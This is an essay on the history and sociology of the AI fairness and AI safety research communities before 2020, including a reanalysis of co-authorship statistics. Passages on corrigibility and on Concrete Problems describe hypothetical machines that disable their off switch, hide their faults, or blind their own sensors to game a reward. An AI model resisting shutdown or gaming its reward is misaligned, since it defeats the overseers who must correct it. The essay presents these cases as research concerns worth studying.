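# Why the AI fairness and AI safety communities stayed separate before 2020

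## The two communities before 2020

Between 2014 and 2019, two groups of researchers formed around the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Fairness researchers studied whether software already used on the public, such as programs that score loan applicants, sort résumés or advise judges, treated some people worse than others. Safety researchers asked how people could control machines as capable as humans or far more so, which nobody had yet built. The two groups had little to do with each other, and people have since disagreed about why.

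The *fairness community* here means the researchers on bias, accountability and transparency who gathered around the FAT/ML workshop series and the conference that grew out of it. The *safety community* means the researchers and funders who wanted to keep advanced AI under control and in line with human aims, and who counted human extinction among the risks. Neither group had a membership list, so their boundaries are blurry.

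### The fairness community

On 12 December 2014, the computing researchers Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal during NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. The workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, soon shortened to FAT/ML, was about the role of machine learning in decisions about people in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. Hardt and Barocas presented it as a response to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which had warned that decisions based on data could discriminate even where nobody intended it. In their abstract on the NeurIPS site, they asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate while losing its discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and whether an outsider could test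 a classifier's compliance with a policy.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the day in Montreal on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and write a book about them, and as far as she knew, nobody else was asking them then. In Montreal she found people from law, computer science and policy working on them together. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had set up browsers with no history, presented some as men and others as women, and found that Google showed the "men" far more advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000. O'Neil noted that the advertisers were really selling job coaching and may have decided for themselves that men would pay for it. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed repairing biased rankings by comparing each person only with others of the same group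 and keeping only the resulting percentile. In O'Neil's example, a mathematics department that wants 40% women among its graduate students ranks women and men separately and admits from the top of each list. She approved of this and called it essentially affirmative action. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described an encrypted paper trail that would let an institution prove it had applied the same procedure to everybody, whether or not the procedure itself was fair.

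Hardt remembers a cooler reception from the rest of the field. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a *Wired* profile, Simonite (2021) quotes him as saying that most peers thought humans were biased and algorithms were not. "People thought it was silly to work on this," he said. He was recalling this seven years later, but the workshop's growth is easier to check. By 2016 it sold out a hall at New York University's law school, with staff from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission in the audience.

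Two other events in 2016 brought this work to a wider public. In *Machine Bias*, the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. It reported that the score wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion. Then on 7 July the White House and a New York University institute held a symposium called "AI Now". Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google, chaired it. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the subtitle referred to the social and economic implications of AI "in the Near-Term", and the focus was inequality, health, labour and ethics, with decisions due in the next five to ten years.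 Crawford and Whittaker turned the symposium into a permanent body, the AI Now Institute, which NYU launched on 15 November 2017.

The fairness community got its own conference, FAT*, on 23 and 24 February 2018, again at New York University's law school. The asterisk, pronounced "star", is a programmer's wildcard, and the blog post "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018" explains that it signalled a wider scope than the machine learning of FAT/ML. In a press release that ACM FAccT still hosts, the organisers promised 17 peer-reviewed papers, over 450 attendees, and two keynote speakers, one from a government department and one from a law school. The conference took its present name, FAccT, after its 2020 meeting, so references to "FAccT" before then mean FAT*.

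### The safety community

The oldest safety institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation. It also changed its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations, as MIRI (2013) explained.

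In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that such a machine could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people had to work out how to control it before it arrived. In his best-known illustration, a machine given the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips pursues it so capably that it uses up everything else. The harm comes from its makers specifying the wrong goal, not from malice or a malfunction.

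On 2 January 2015, three weeks after the Montreal workshop, AI researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs began to arrive in San Juan for a long weekend hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old and aimed to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists prominent members of the AI establishment on the organising committee, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. The institute admitted no journalists and barred anyone from repeating a talk without the speaker's permission.

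One session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom and Elon Musk among its speakers and Yudkowsky on its panel. But the meeting also made some room for present-day harms. Two of its four themes were economics and law, and those sessions covered jobs lost to automation and liability for accidents with self-driving cars. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave the first talk. However, the institute's caption to the group photograph does not name Hardt, Barocas or O'Neil.

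An open letter followed on 11 January, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that the early signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them DeepMind's founders and Yudkowsky. That same month, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research.

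On 11 December 2015, OpenAI announced its launch as a non-profit laboratory, with the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need for financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the announcement, had both been in Puerto Rico. Copies of the announcement made at the time matter because the wording on OpenAI's site now differs from the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute that same day, in *OpenAI Announced*. The site now says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while Conn's copy has "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible".

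In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). He thought a robot should learn what people want by watching them, because asking designers to write down human values "would probably be a disaster", as he said in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*. The Future of Life Institute held a second conference, on "beneficial AI", at Asilomar in California in 2017. Its third, in Puerto Rico in 2019, was titled "Beneficial AGI", for artificial general intelligence, which means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

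### What counted as a problem, and as a result

Fairness researchers typically studied how decisions about individuals differed between groups. They measured these differences, defined mathematically which ones were acceptable, or developed methods to reduce them.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at the first FAT* conference, is the clearest example of fairness research that measures. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They first sorted the faces in two benchmark collections by a scale of skin types that dermatologists use, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. High accuracy on such a benchmark could therefore hide poor accuracy on darker faces. So they assembled a balanced collection and ran three companies' products on it. The products misclassified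 darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The finding concerned products on sale, and the vendors could act on it. IBM and Microsoft both issued contrite statements, according to Simonite.

Safety researchers had no product to test. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), published eleven days after the Montreal workshop, describes three difficulties with any future machine smarter than its makers: getting it to pursue its given goals reliably, specifying goals that are actually good, and making sure it helps its programmers correct it, since their first version will contain mistakes. The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned", and *alignment* has since become the usual word for the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.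 Later writers often apply the word to present-day systems too, which the 2014 definition does not cover.

The problem of correction, which MIRI's researchers named *corrigibility*, illustrates their work. Suppose that a machine chooses whichever action best serves its goal. If its programmers switch it off or give it a new goal, the old goal goes unserved. A machine capable enough to foresee this has a reason to prevent it, whatever its goal, by disabling the switch or hiding its faults. MIRI's researchers wanted to describe mathematically a machine without that incentive. They set an unusual standard for success, requiring both a working system that seemed to meet the challenges and a theory of why confidence in it was justified. Fairness researchers could show a harm by counting errors, while safety researchers of MIRI's kind were trying to rule out a harm by argument before any errors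 had occurred.

Some safety research took a different approach from MIRI's. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophers' worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task or from exploiting loopholes in how its designers score it. Researchers can study these questions on ordinary machine learning systems.

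Three more terms are common in the safety community. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. *Longtermism* is the view that the effect of present actions on the far future is a moral priority now. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that if those people matter as much as the living, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction protects an enormous amount of good. Effective altruists who accept this argument tend to rank existential risks high among the causes worth funding, and AI high among existential risks. But someone who expects dangerous machines within a few decades can worry about them for the sake of people already alive, without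 holding any view about the far future.

### "Fairness" and "AI ethics"

Later sources seldom mention a fairness community. They contrast "AI safety" with "AI ethics", which is a broader field than fairness. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as drawing on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, with remedies that include regulation and giving affected people a say in how systems are designed. Fairness, accountability and transparency make up one framework within AI ethics.

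The field grew into that description over several years. According to Simonite, speakers at the 2016 FAT/ML meeting mostly debated definitions of fairness that a programmer could put into code, and talked less about how economic pressure or structural racism might shape the systems. AI Now had a broader remit from the start. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists civil rights, biased data, labour and automation, and also "safety and infrastructure". By the end of the decade, researchers in the field were asking whether some technologies should be off-limits. An explanation that fits the AI ethics of the 2020s may therefore be a poor fit for the computer scientists and lawyers in Montreal in 2014. The two communities shared the label "AI ethics" early on; "AI ethics?" is an item on the Puerto Rico programme of January 2015.

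### Six explanations

The question has become pressing because the division lasted. In a study of 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same community, and they argue that policy frameworks and safety benchmarks increasingly split along the same line. Anyone who hopes to bring the communities together needs to know why they separated, and the public quarrels over the open letters of 2023 may have altered how people remember the earlier years.

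Six explanations compete, though several could be true together:

- The communities worked on harms at different distances in time, and had different threat models, meaning accounts of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it and who would suffer.
- They came from different academic disciplines and published in different places by different rules.
- Different funders paid for their work.
- They lived in different cities and moved in different circles of friends and colleagues.
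- They differed in politics, class, race and gender.
- They disliked or distrusted each other personally, and stayed apart for that reason.

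## What "separate" means and how to test an explanation of it

All six explanations start from the premise that the two communities were separate, but "separate" can mean different things. Two groups may share no members and still be on good terms. An explanation may also account for one kind of separation but not another. For example, living in different cities makes it harder to write a paper together but hardly stops people from reading each other's papers.

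### Four conditions

At least four conditions pass under the name of separation:

- **No overlap in members.** Hardly anyone belongs to both groups, writes papers with someone from the other group or goes to its meetings.
- **No mutual reading.** Members of each group neither cite the other's work nor use its results.
- **Competition for resources.** Money, jobs or public attention that go to one group are lost to the other.
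- **Hostility.** Members of one group think the other's work worthless or harmful, or its members dishonest.

None of these implies the others. Kidney specialists and bridge engineers share no members and do not read each other's work, but they have nothing to fight over. Two laboratories racing for the same discovery compete hard and read each other's papers closely. People cannot resent a group they have never heard of, so anyone who says that fairness and safety researchers avoided each other in 2014 out of dislike must first show that they knew of each other.

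Writers on the divide have picked different conditions, often without saying so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, define it as competition for scarce resources such as funding and public attention. Roytburg and Miller measured overlap in members by looking at who writes papers with whom. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), an article on sorting AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones, warns that researchers who identify with either side can end up misunderstanding each other, which is closest to a failure of reading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write of tensions between "two overlapping communities", so on their account groups can have friction without being fully distinct.

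Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list four ways in which researchers deal with the tensions. In *radical confrontation* they try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement* they deliberately avoid discussing the differences, for instance by asking everyone to stick to the technical work. In *compartmentalized coexistence* they share conferences and committees but talk past each other, and in *critical bridging* they spell out their disagreements while looking for problems to work on together. The list suits the 2020s, when most people in either field knew that the other existed. It leaves out people who are simply unaware of each other, as researchers in the two fields may have been in 2014. The documents also can't be used to distinguish unawareness from deliberate disengagement, because neither leaves a trace in them.

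"Separate" here mainly means that, from 2014 to 2019, few people belonged to both communities and each made little use of the other's work. Competition and hostility are better treated as possible causes of the separation than as part of it. Otherwise, a quarrel over money could be counted as both part of the separation and an explanation for it.

### Was there ever a whole to split?

In July 2023, the linguist Emily Bender published *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* after two journalists asked her about an apparent schism between people who fear all-powerful machines and people who study the harms automation does now. In the opening paragraph, which the technology news site OODA Loop reprinted, she objected to the word because a schism happens to something that was once whole, so using it implies that fairness and safety researchers once formed a single group.

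The founding dates support her, as MIRI was already fourteen years old when Hardt and Barocas held their workshop. Neither group broke away from the other or from a shared parent organisation. Anyone who calls the separation a "schism" would have to name a time when the same people did both kinds of work, or at least thought of them as one subject.

If Bender is right about the origins, the separation may need no special cause. Most pairs of research groups have nothing to do with each other, and people don't usually ask why. In that case, it would be a mistake to search the years around 2014 for an event or motive that drove these two apart.

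But her point doesn't settle the question, because these two groups had more reason to meet than most. Both drew on machine learning researchers, wanted to prevent harm from AI, and for a time used the label "AI ethics". Both also worried about machines that do what their makers specified and cause harm anyway, whether by scoring loan applicants accurately but unfairly or by turning everything into paperclips. So the useful question is why they did not merge, or at least mix, once both existed.

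It is easier to explain why two communities never merged than why one community split, because weaker causes are enough. A split takes a quarrel or a rival institution, but two communities may stay separate just because nobody in either had a reason to contact the other. The later sections therefore treat each explanation as a possible obstacle to contact, and some of these obstacles may be quite small.

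Even without any obstacle, the fairness and safety communities would not have merged completely, because people mostly work with others who share their subject. Judging whether contact between them was surprisingly low therefore requires an estimate of how much contact to expect anyway.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to supply such a comparison for 2020–2025. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, of which four were on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy systems. They chose 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics,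 and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers. To build the co-author network, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

Their headline figure is the network's overall *homophily*, the share of ties that join members of the same group, which is 83.1%. They also report that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety author are with another safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author are with another ethics author.

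It looks odd that the overall rate is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a tie between the two fields lowers the rate of each field but counts only once in the total. Suppose that there are 100 such cross-field ties. Then:

- safety–safety ties number about 277, because 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics–ethics ties number about 214, because 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- the overall rate is (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 = 83.1%

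This exactly matches the published figure and leaves no room for ties to mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left those ties out. They do not say so, but the same sum also reproduces their other overall rates to within rounding.

If the inference is right, the 83.1% covers a minority of the people in the network. Of the 4,564 people who had published repeatedly, 2,328 (51%) were mixed authors, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields at least once.

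Under the published definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have a joint paper among the 6,442, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Yet the rates imply many ties between the two groups. The network may include joint papers from outside the filtered set. Or Roytburg and Miller may have used a looser rule here, such as assigning each mixed author to the side they leaned towards, in which case the 83.1% would cover every author after all.

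The comparison with chance hardly depends on this. Without the mixed authors, there are 1,233 safety authors (55.1%) and 1,003 ethics authors (44.9%). If they chose co-authors at random, the share of ties within a field would be 0.551² + 0.449², or about 51%. Using each field's share of ties instead of its share of authors, calculated from the three published rates, also gives about 51%. Cross-field ties therefore made up about 17% of the total, roughly a third of the 49% expected from random mixing.

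But random mixing is a strict standard, because people tend to write papers with colleagues who work on the same thing. Specialists in translation and in speech recognition would presumably fail it too. Showing that safety and ethics were *unusually* far apart would require the same figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, which Roytburg and Miller don't give.

They used two null models to check that the pattern was not due to chance. A null model is an artificial network that lacks the effect being studied, so researchers can see what they would measure without it.

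- **Shuffled labels.** They kept every tie in place and dealt out the labels "safety" and "ethics" again at random. If the real homophily is higher than in nearly all the shuffled versions, then who writes with whom is connected to field.
- **Rewired ties.** They kept each author's number of ties but swapped the partners at random. This checks whether the pattern could arise merely because some authors have many co-authors and others few.

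They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either model, so the pattern is real. But neither model holds fixed an author's topic, employer, city or politics, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish between causes. All six explanations would predict high homophily. Roytburg and Miller conclude from the two fields' overlap in subject matter that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The network does not support that conclusion over the more ordinary one that people preferred to work on their own topics.

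Their other measurements suggest a weaker separation than the headline. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five co-authorships would connect. This was true of 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each field, against 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels. The appendix to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint gives the rates within each field as well:

| Longest chain allowed | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
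|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics author was more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety author within five steps than another ethics author. Same-field pairs connected 19.3% of the time on average, below the 21.5% expected by chance, so about half of the cross-field shortfall also appears within fields. This half probably arises because shuffling gives "safety" and "ethics" labels to some of the mixed authors, who seem to be better connected. Cross-field pairs were 2.4 percentage points less likely than same-field pairs to connect within five steps. At seven steps the difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. These figures suggest that ethics researchers were loosely connected to each other as well as somewhat separate from safety researchers.

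Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people link the fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the labels are shuffled, though, they still lie on 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore reflects AI research in general, where a few very prolific people connect almost everybody, and only about five points are specific to this divide. The fragility they find in these links is also mostly general to AI research. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cuts the share to 13.2%, but it falls just as steeply in the shuffled networks, to 14.1%.

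The data provide only limited evidence about the communities before 2020, partly because the keyword list for safety is broad. It includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so someone who studies why image classifiers fail on blurry pictures may count as a safety author even if they have never thought about human extinction. Many people in the network would not belong to the safety community as defined here.

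The data also begin in 2020, and the field then grew rapidly. Roytburg and Miller have 510 papers for 2020 and 1,871 for 2024. Silva (2026) counted 69,290 papers at ten leading conferences in *Whose Safety?* and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 of 6,946) to 6.4% in 2025. So most of the safety authors in such a network probably entered the field in 2020 or later. They may have inherited their habits from the earlier years or formed them in the 2020s.

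### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than co-authorship. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved in July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, two ethics conferences that began in 2018. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted to safety alone, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations and various individuals.

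To compare the fields over time, the researchers used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then paired every ethics paper with every safety paper from the same year and averaged the similarity of the pairs. This average rose over the years. Safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper more than ethics papers moved towards the typical safety paper.

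Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may recently have made all scientific prose more alike. Another possible reason for the similarity is that language models became a main subject of research in both fields, as in most of machine learning, and papers on the same kind of system will resemble each other whatever their purpose. Comparing both fields' papers with unrelated machine learning papers would help distinguish this effect from a real convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no such comparison.

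They also read the papers for content, and one of them assigned each to categories of risk and remedy. Both fields studied the opacity of AI systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable when a system failed, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Some methods were used mostly in one field. For example, ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in studying or designing it, which safety researchers almost never did. In Silva's count, 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers.

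Similar topics do not show that researchers in either field were reading the other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field can rediscover ideas from the other without citing them, so textual similarity could rise for years while the two communities went on ignoring each other. Their study does give a reason to doubt that subject matter alone keeps the fields apart today, since the fields overlap on several problems and researchers still mostly publish with people in their own field.

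### Measurements for 2014–2019

Roytburg and Miller call their study the first large-scale quantitative evidence of the divide, but it doesn't cover the years before 2020. The ethics half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection goes back only to 2018.

The closest thing to a measurement of the earlier period is a count of publications. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases in January 2020 for papers on eleven topics published up to 2019, and found a marked increase in research since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also shows safety publications increasing since 2016. But neither count includes ties between authors, so neither can show how much researchers in the two fields interacted.

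Juric and colleagues treated AI ethics as a branch of "AI safety". Under technical safety, they put fairness in the same category as value alignment and *reward hacking* (exploiting loopholes in the scoring). So in early 2020, three researchers in Zagreb could survey the work of both communities and treat it as one field. This is weak evidence against the idea that the subjects were too different to combine, but it doesn't show whether the people doing the work saw them as one field.

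Juric and colleagues also mention a problem that would affect any attempt to repeat Roytburg and Miller's analysis for these years. A good deal of the research they found interesting was never published in peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it appeared only in blog posts and their comments, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. A network of conference papers would miss the people who did this work or show them with few ties to anyone. The safety community would then look more isolated than it was from everyone, including fairness researchers.

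There is no equivalent of the 83.1% for 2014–2019 yet. The evidence consists of programmes, guest lists, research agendas, grant records and articles. These can show that particular people met or read each other and what each group cared about, but not the overall rate of contact.

### Three tests for an explanation

The communities differed in many ways, and with this kind of evidence it is easy to make almost any difference sound like a plausible reason they stayed apart. The later sections therefore apply three tests to each explanation.

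**Timing** is the test of whether the supposed cause came first. The communities were already distinct in December 2014 and January 2015, when their members met three weeks apart in Montreal and San Juan. Something that began in 2018, such as the FAT* conference, cannot explain why they were separate then. It could still explain why the groups did not mix in 2019, because they could have merged in any year. The quarrels of 2023 came too late to explain any of the separation before 2020.

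Cause and effect are also easiest to confuse on questions of timing. Two groups whose members never meet will develop different jargon, different heroes and perhaps a low opinion of each other. A later observer may mistake these effects for the original causes of the separation, although they can also help to keep the groups apart once they develop.

To pass the **difference** test, a proposed cause must distinguish the two groups. For example, both communities were small and new in 2014, and many researchers in the wider field took neither very seriously. Being small and new therefore cannot by itself explain why the communities stayed apart, because it might equally have pushed them together. The test also catches explanations that rest on a caricature. If someone says that one side cared about policy and the other did not, a single conference programme from the other side that includes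 policy sessions is enough to cast doubt on the claim.

Passing this test is weak support for an explanation on its own, since any two groups differ in many ways and most differences don't keep them apart. Statisticians and doctors differ in training, pay and vocabulary, yet they write many papers together. A proponent also needs to say how the difference would hinder contact, and the difference must be more than a restatement of the separation. For example, "They went to different meetings" nearly restates the fact that the two groups did not mix, unless they had an independent reason for going to different meetings.

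**Variation** is a test of whether contact was greater where the proposed cause was weak or absent. If distance kept the communities apart, fairness and safety researchers in the same city should have had more contact with each other than those who lived far apart. If they did not, distance was probably unimportant, even if the typical members lived far apart. Similarly, if an obstacle disappeared in some year, contact should have increased afterwards.

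This test is the hardest to pass and the most informative, because the possible causes occurred together. A typical safety researcher may have differed from a typical fairness researcher in training, funder, city and outlook all at once, so comparing typical members cannot show which difference kept the communities separate. Studying unusual people can show this, such as a safety researcher with a fairness researcher's training, or someone with ties to both cities.

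There are few such people, and they may have been unusual in other ways. Someone who went to both communities' meetings may have done so out of exceptional curiosity, regardless of who funded them or where they lived. A handful of cases can therefore make an explanation more or less credible, but cannot settle it. The test also cannot be applied to a cause that affected every member of one community and nobody in the other.

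An explanation that fails the test of timing or difference is seriously weakened for the years concerned. One that passes both remains a candidate even if there is no variation to test it against. Each explanation should also be weighed against a possibility that follows from Bender's argument, that no particular obstacle existed and two young groups in a very large field simply continued their own work.

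### Documents and memories

The tests require dates and evidence of what people thought at the time. For both, a *contemporaneous source*, one written in the period it describes, is generally better than a recollection.

People forget, but the more serious problem here is that later events influence what they remember. Someone who spent 2023 arguing with safety researchers will recall a slight from 2016 more easily than a pleasant lunch. They may also see the slight as the start of the conflict, even though it meant little at the time. People on the other side will do the same, and both sides can be honest. This is *retrospective projection*, which means attributing to an earlier period motives or conflicts that are documented only later. Someone writing in 2016 could not make this mistake because they did not know that a public quarrel was coming.

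Recollections also tend to be vague about dates. In 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported that until recently, people who worked on algorithmic bias and surveillance had seen their fields as entirely separate from AI safety. This fits Bender's account well, but "until recently" could cover 2014 or only 2021, and the statement describes what many people thought without quoting any of them from the time. Even if it is true, it is weak evidence for the period before 2020.

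Sources from the time have their own faults, and these favour some explanations over others. People rarely put dislike in a press release or a research agenda, and the Puerto Rico meeting was off the record. If hostility existed, much of it would have been expressed privately, so its absence from public documents is weaker evidence than a grant's absence from a list of grants. Money and place leave better records than feelings do, which could make explanations based on them look stronger than they are.

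Documents can also change after publication, as OpenAI's launch announcement did. Many were also written to persuade. An institute seeking donations had reason to stress how neglected its problem was, and the organisers of a new conference had reason to stress how broadly they had reached out.

A recollection can outweigh a document, especially on private matters. It deserves more weight if it is specific enough to check, if people from both communities agree on it, or if it is awkward for the person telling it. The date of a source matters too. The paper by Juric and colleagues and *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* both appeared in the first weeks of 2020, just outside the period but too early to be influenced by the events of 2023. An interview given in 2021 is more exposed to hindsight than those papers, but less than the memoirs and blog posts that followed the open letters.

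## Different time horizons and threat models

The two communities may have stayed apart simply because they worked on different problems. If neither had much to offer the other, money, geography or dislike may not be needed to explain the separation.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Fairness researchers worked on harms in the present, and safety researchers on harms that were probably decades away.
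2. The harms also differed in kind. An unfair score costs particular people a loan or their freedom, while a machine beyond human control could kill everyone.
3. Because of these differences, methods for dealing with one kind of harm were of little use against the other.
4. Researchers seek out people in another field mainly when they can use that field's methods or results.

If all four premises are true, fairness and safety researchers had little reason to meet. The timing is consistent with this argument, since the Montreal abstract and MIRI's agenda, both from December 2014, already dealt with different harms. But the premises about dates and methods are weaker than they seem.

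### Sharing a horizon without sharing a threat

The time horizon of a piece of research is how far ahead the harm it studies lies. Researchers can share a time horizon without sharing a threat model. Someone who checks a lender's software for discrimination and someone who checks whether hackers can take over a car both study present risks, but they have different culprits and victims in mind.

Threats with different time horizons can share the same underlying fault. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Such a robot would be a nuisance, and a company might sell one within a few years. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a distant catastrophe, but it has the same fault, because its goal also leaves out most of what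 its makers wanted.

If different time horizons kept the fairness and safety communities apart, the two should have mixed more wherever safety researchers worked on present-day systems. Different threat models would have kept them apart even there.

### Four distinctions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

People who wrote about the divide before 2020 mostly described it in terms of time. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, referred to "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". One dealt with immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain, longer-term concerns such as AI with broad superhuman abilities.

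A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected that this pair of terms bundles at least four distinctions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the research is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it is about immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether it deals with well-understood problems or speculative ones.
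- **Extremity:** whether the researcher considers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

Writers often switched between meanings of "near-term" and "long-term" without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy. Brundage defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

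All four distinctions are matters of degree. *Gender Shades* and MIRI's agenda sit near opposite ends of every one, which is why a single pair of words seems to fit them. *Concrete Problems* doesn't sit at either end:

| | Buolamwini and Gebru | MIRI | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Products on sale | Machines smarter than their makers | Current machine learning and its successors |
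| Impacts | Immediate | Once such machines exist | Soon, and growing as AI takes on more tasks |
| Certainty | Measured error rates | Reasoning from assumptions | Hypothetical cases, with experiments to run |
| Extremity | One misclassified person at a time | Possibly everyone | From a broken vase to an overloaded power grid |

Some problems don't fit neatly under either "near-term" or "long-term". Current software might do damage that lasts for generations, for instance if biased decisions about loans and jobs made inequality permanent. Someone who cares only about the distant future could therefore have reason to study a biased hiring program. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives a similar example, in which algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies combine to lock in extreme global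 inequality.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also mapped several institutions by the capabilities of the AI systems they studied and how soon the impacts would occur. They placed the AI Now Institute at current systems and immediate impacts. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which was concerned with extreme risks, studied mostly long-run impacts, but of systems ranging from today's to very advanced ones. The two institutions therefore overlapped in the technology they studied but differed in how far ahead they looked for its effects.

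Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the division really came from a tension between certainty and extremity. The most extreme outcomes are generally the most speculative, so researchers who insist on well-understood problems will rarely choose the same topics as those who insist on the largest ones. On this account, the communities' different time horizons were partly a side effect of that tension. Safety researchers looked far ahead because they expected the largest harms there, while fairness researchers studied present harms because they could observe them.

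### What researchers wrote at the time

Jacob Steinhardt, a safety researcher who was then a doctoral student in machine learning, made this choice explicitly in a 2015 essay. He asked whether AI deserved the same care that engineers give to a bridge, and whether it also deserved extra precautions.

Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, answered yes to the question about ordinary care, even in the short term. He complained that existing machine learning models were opaque, hard to divide into parts, fragile and poorly understood. For example, a program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on a similar-looking one. In Montreal a few months earlier, Hardt and Barocas had also worried about models that outsiders could not check.

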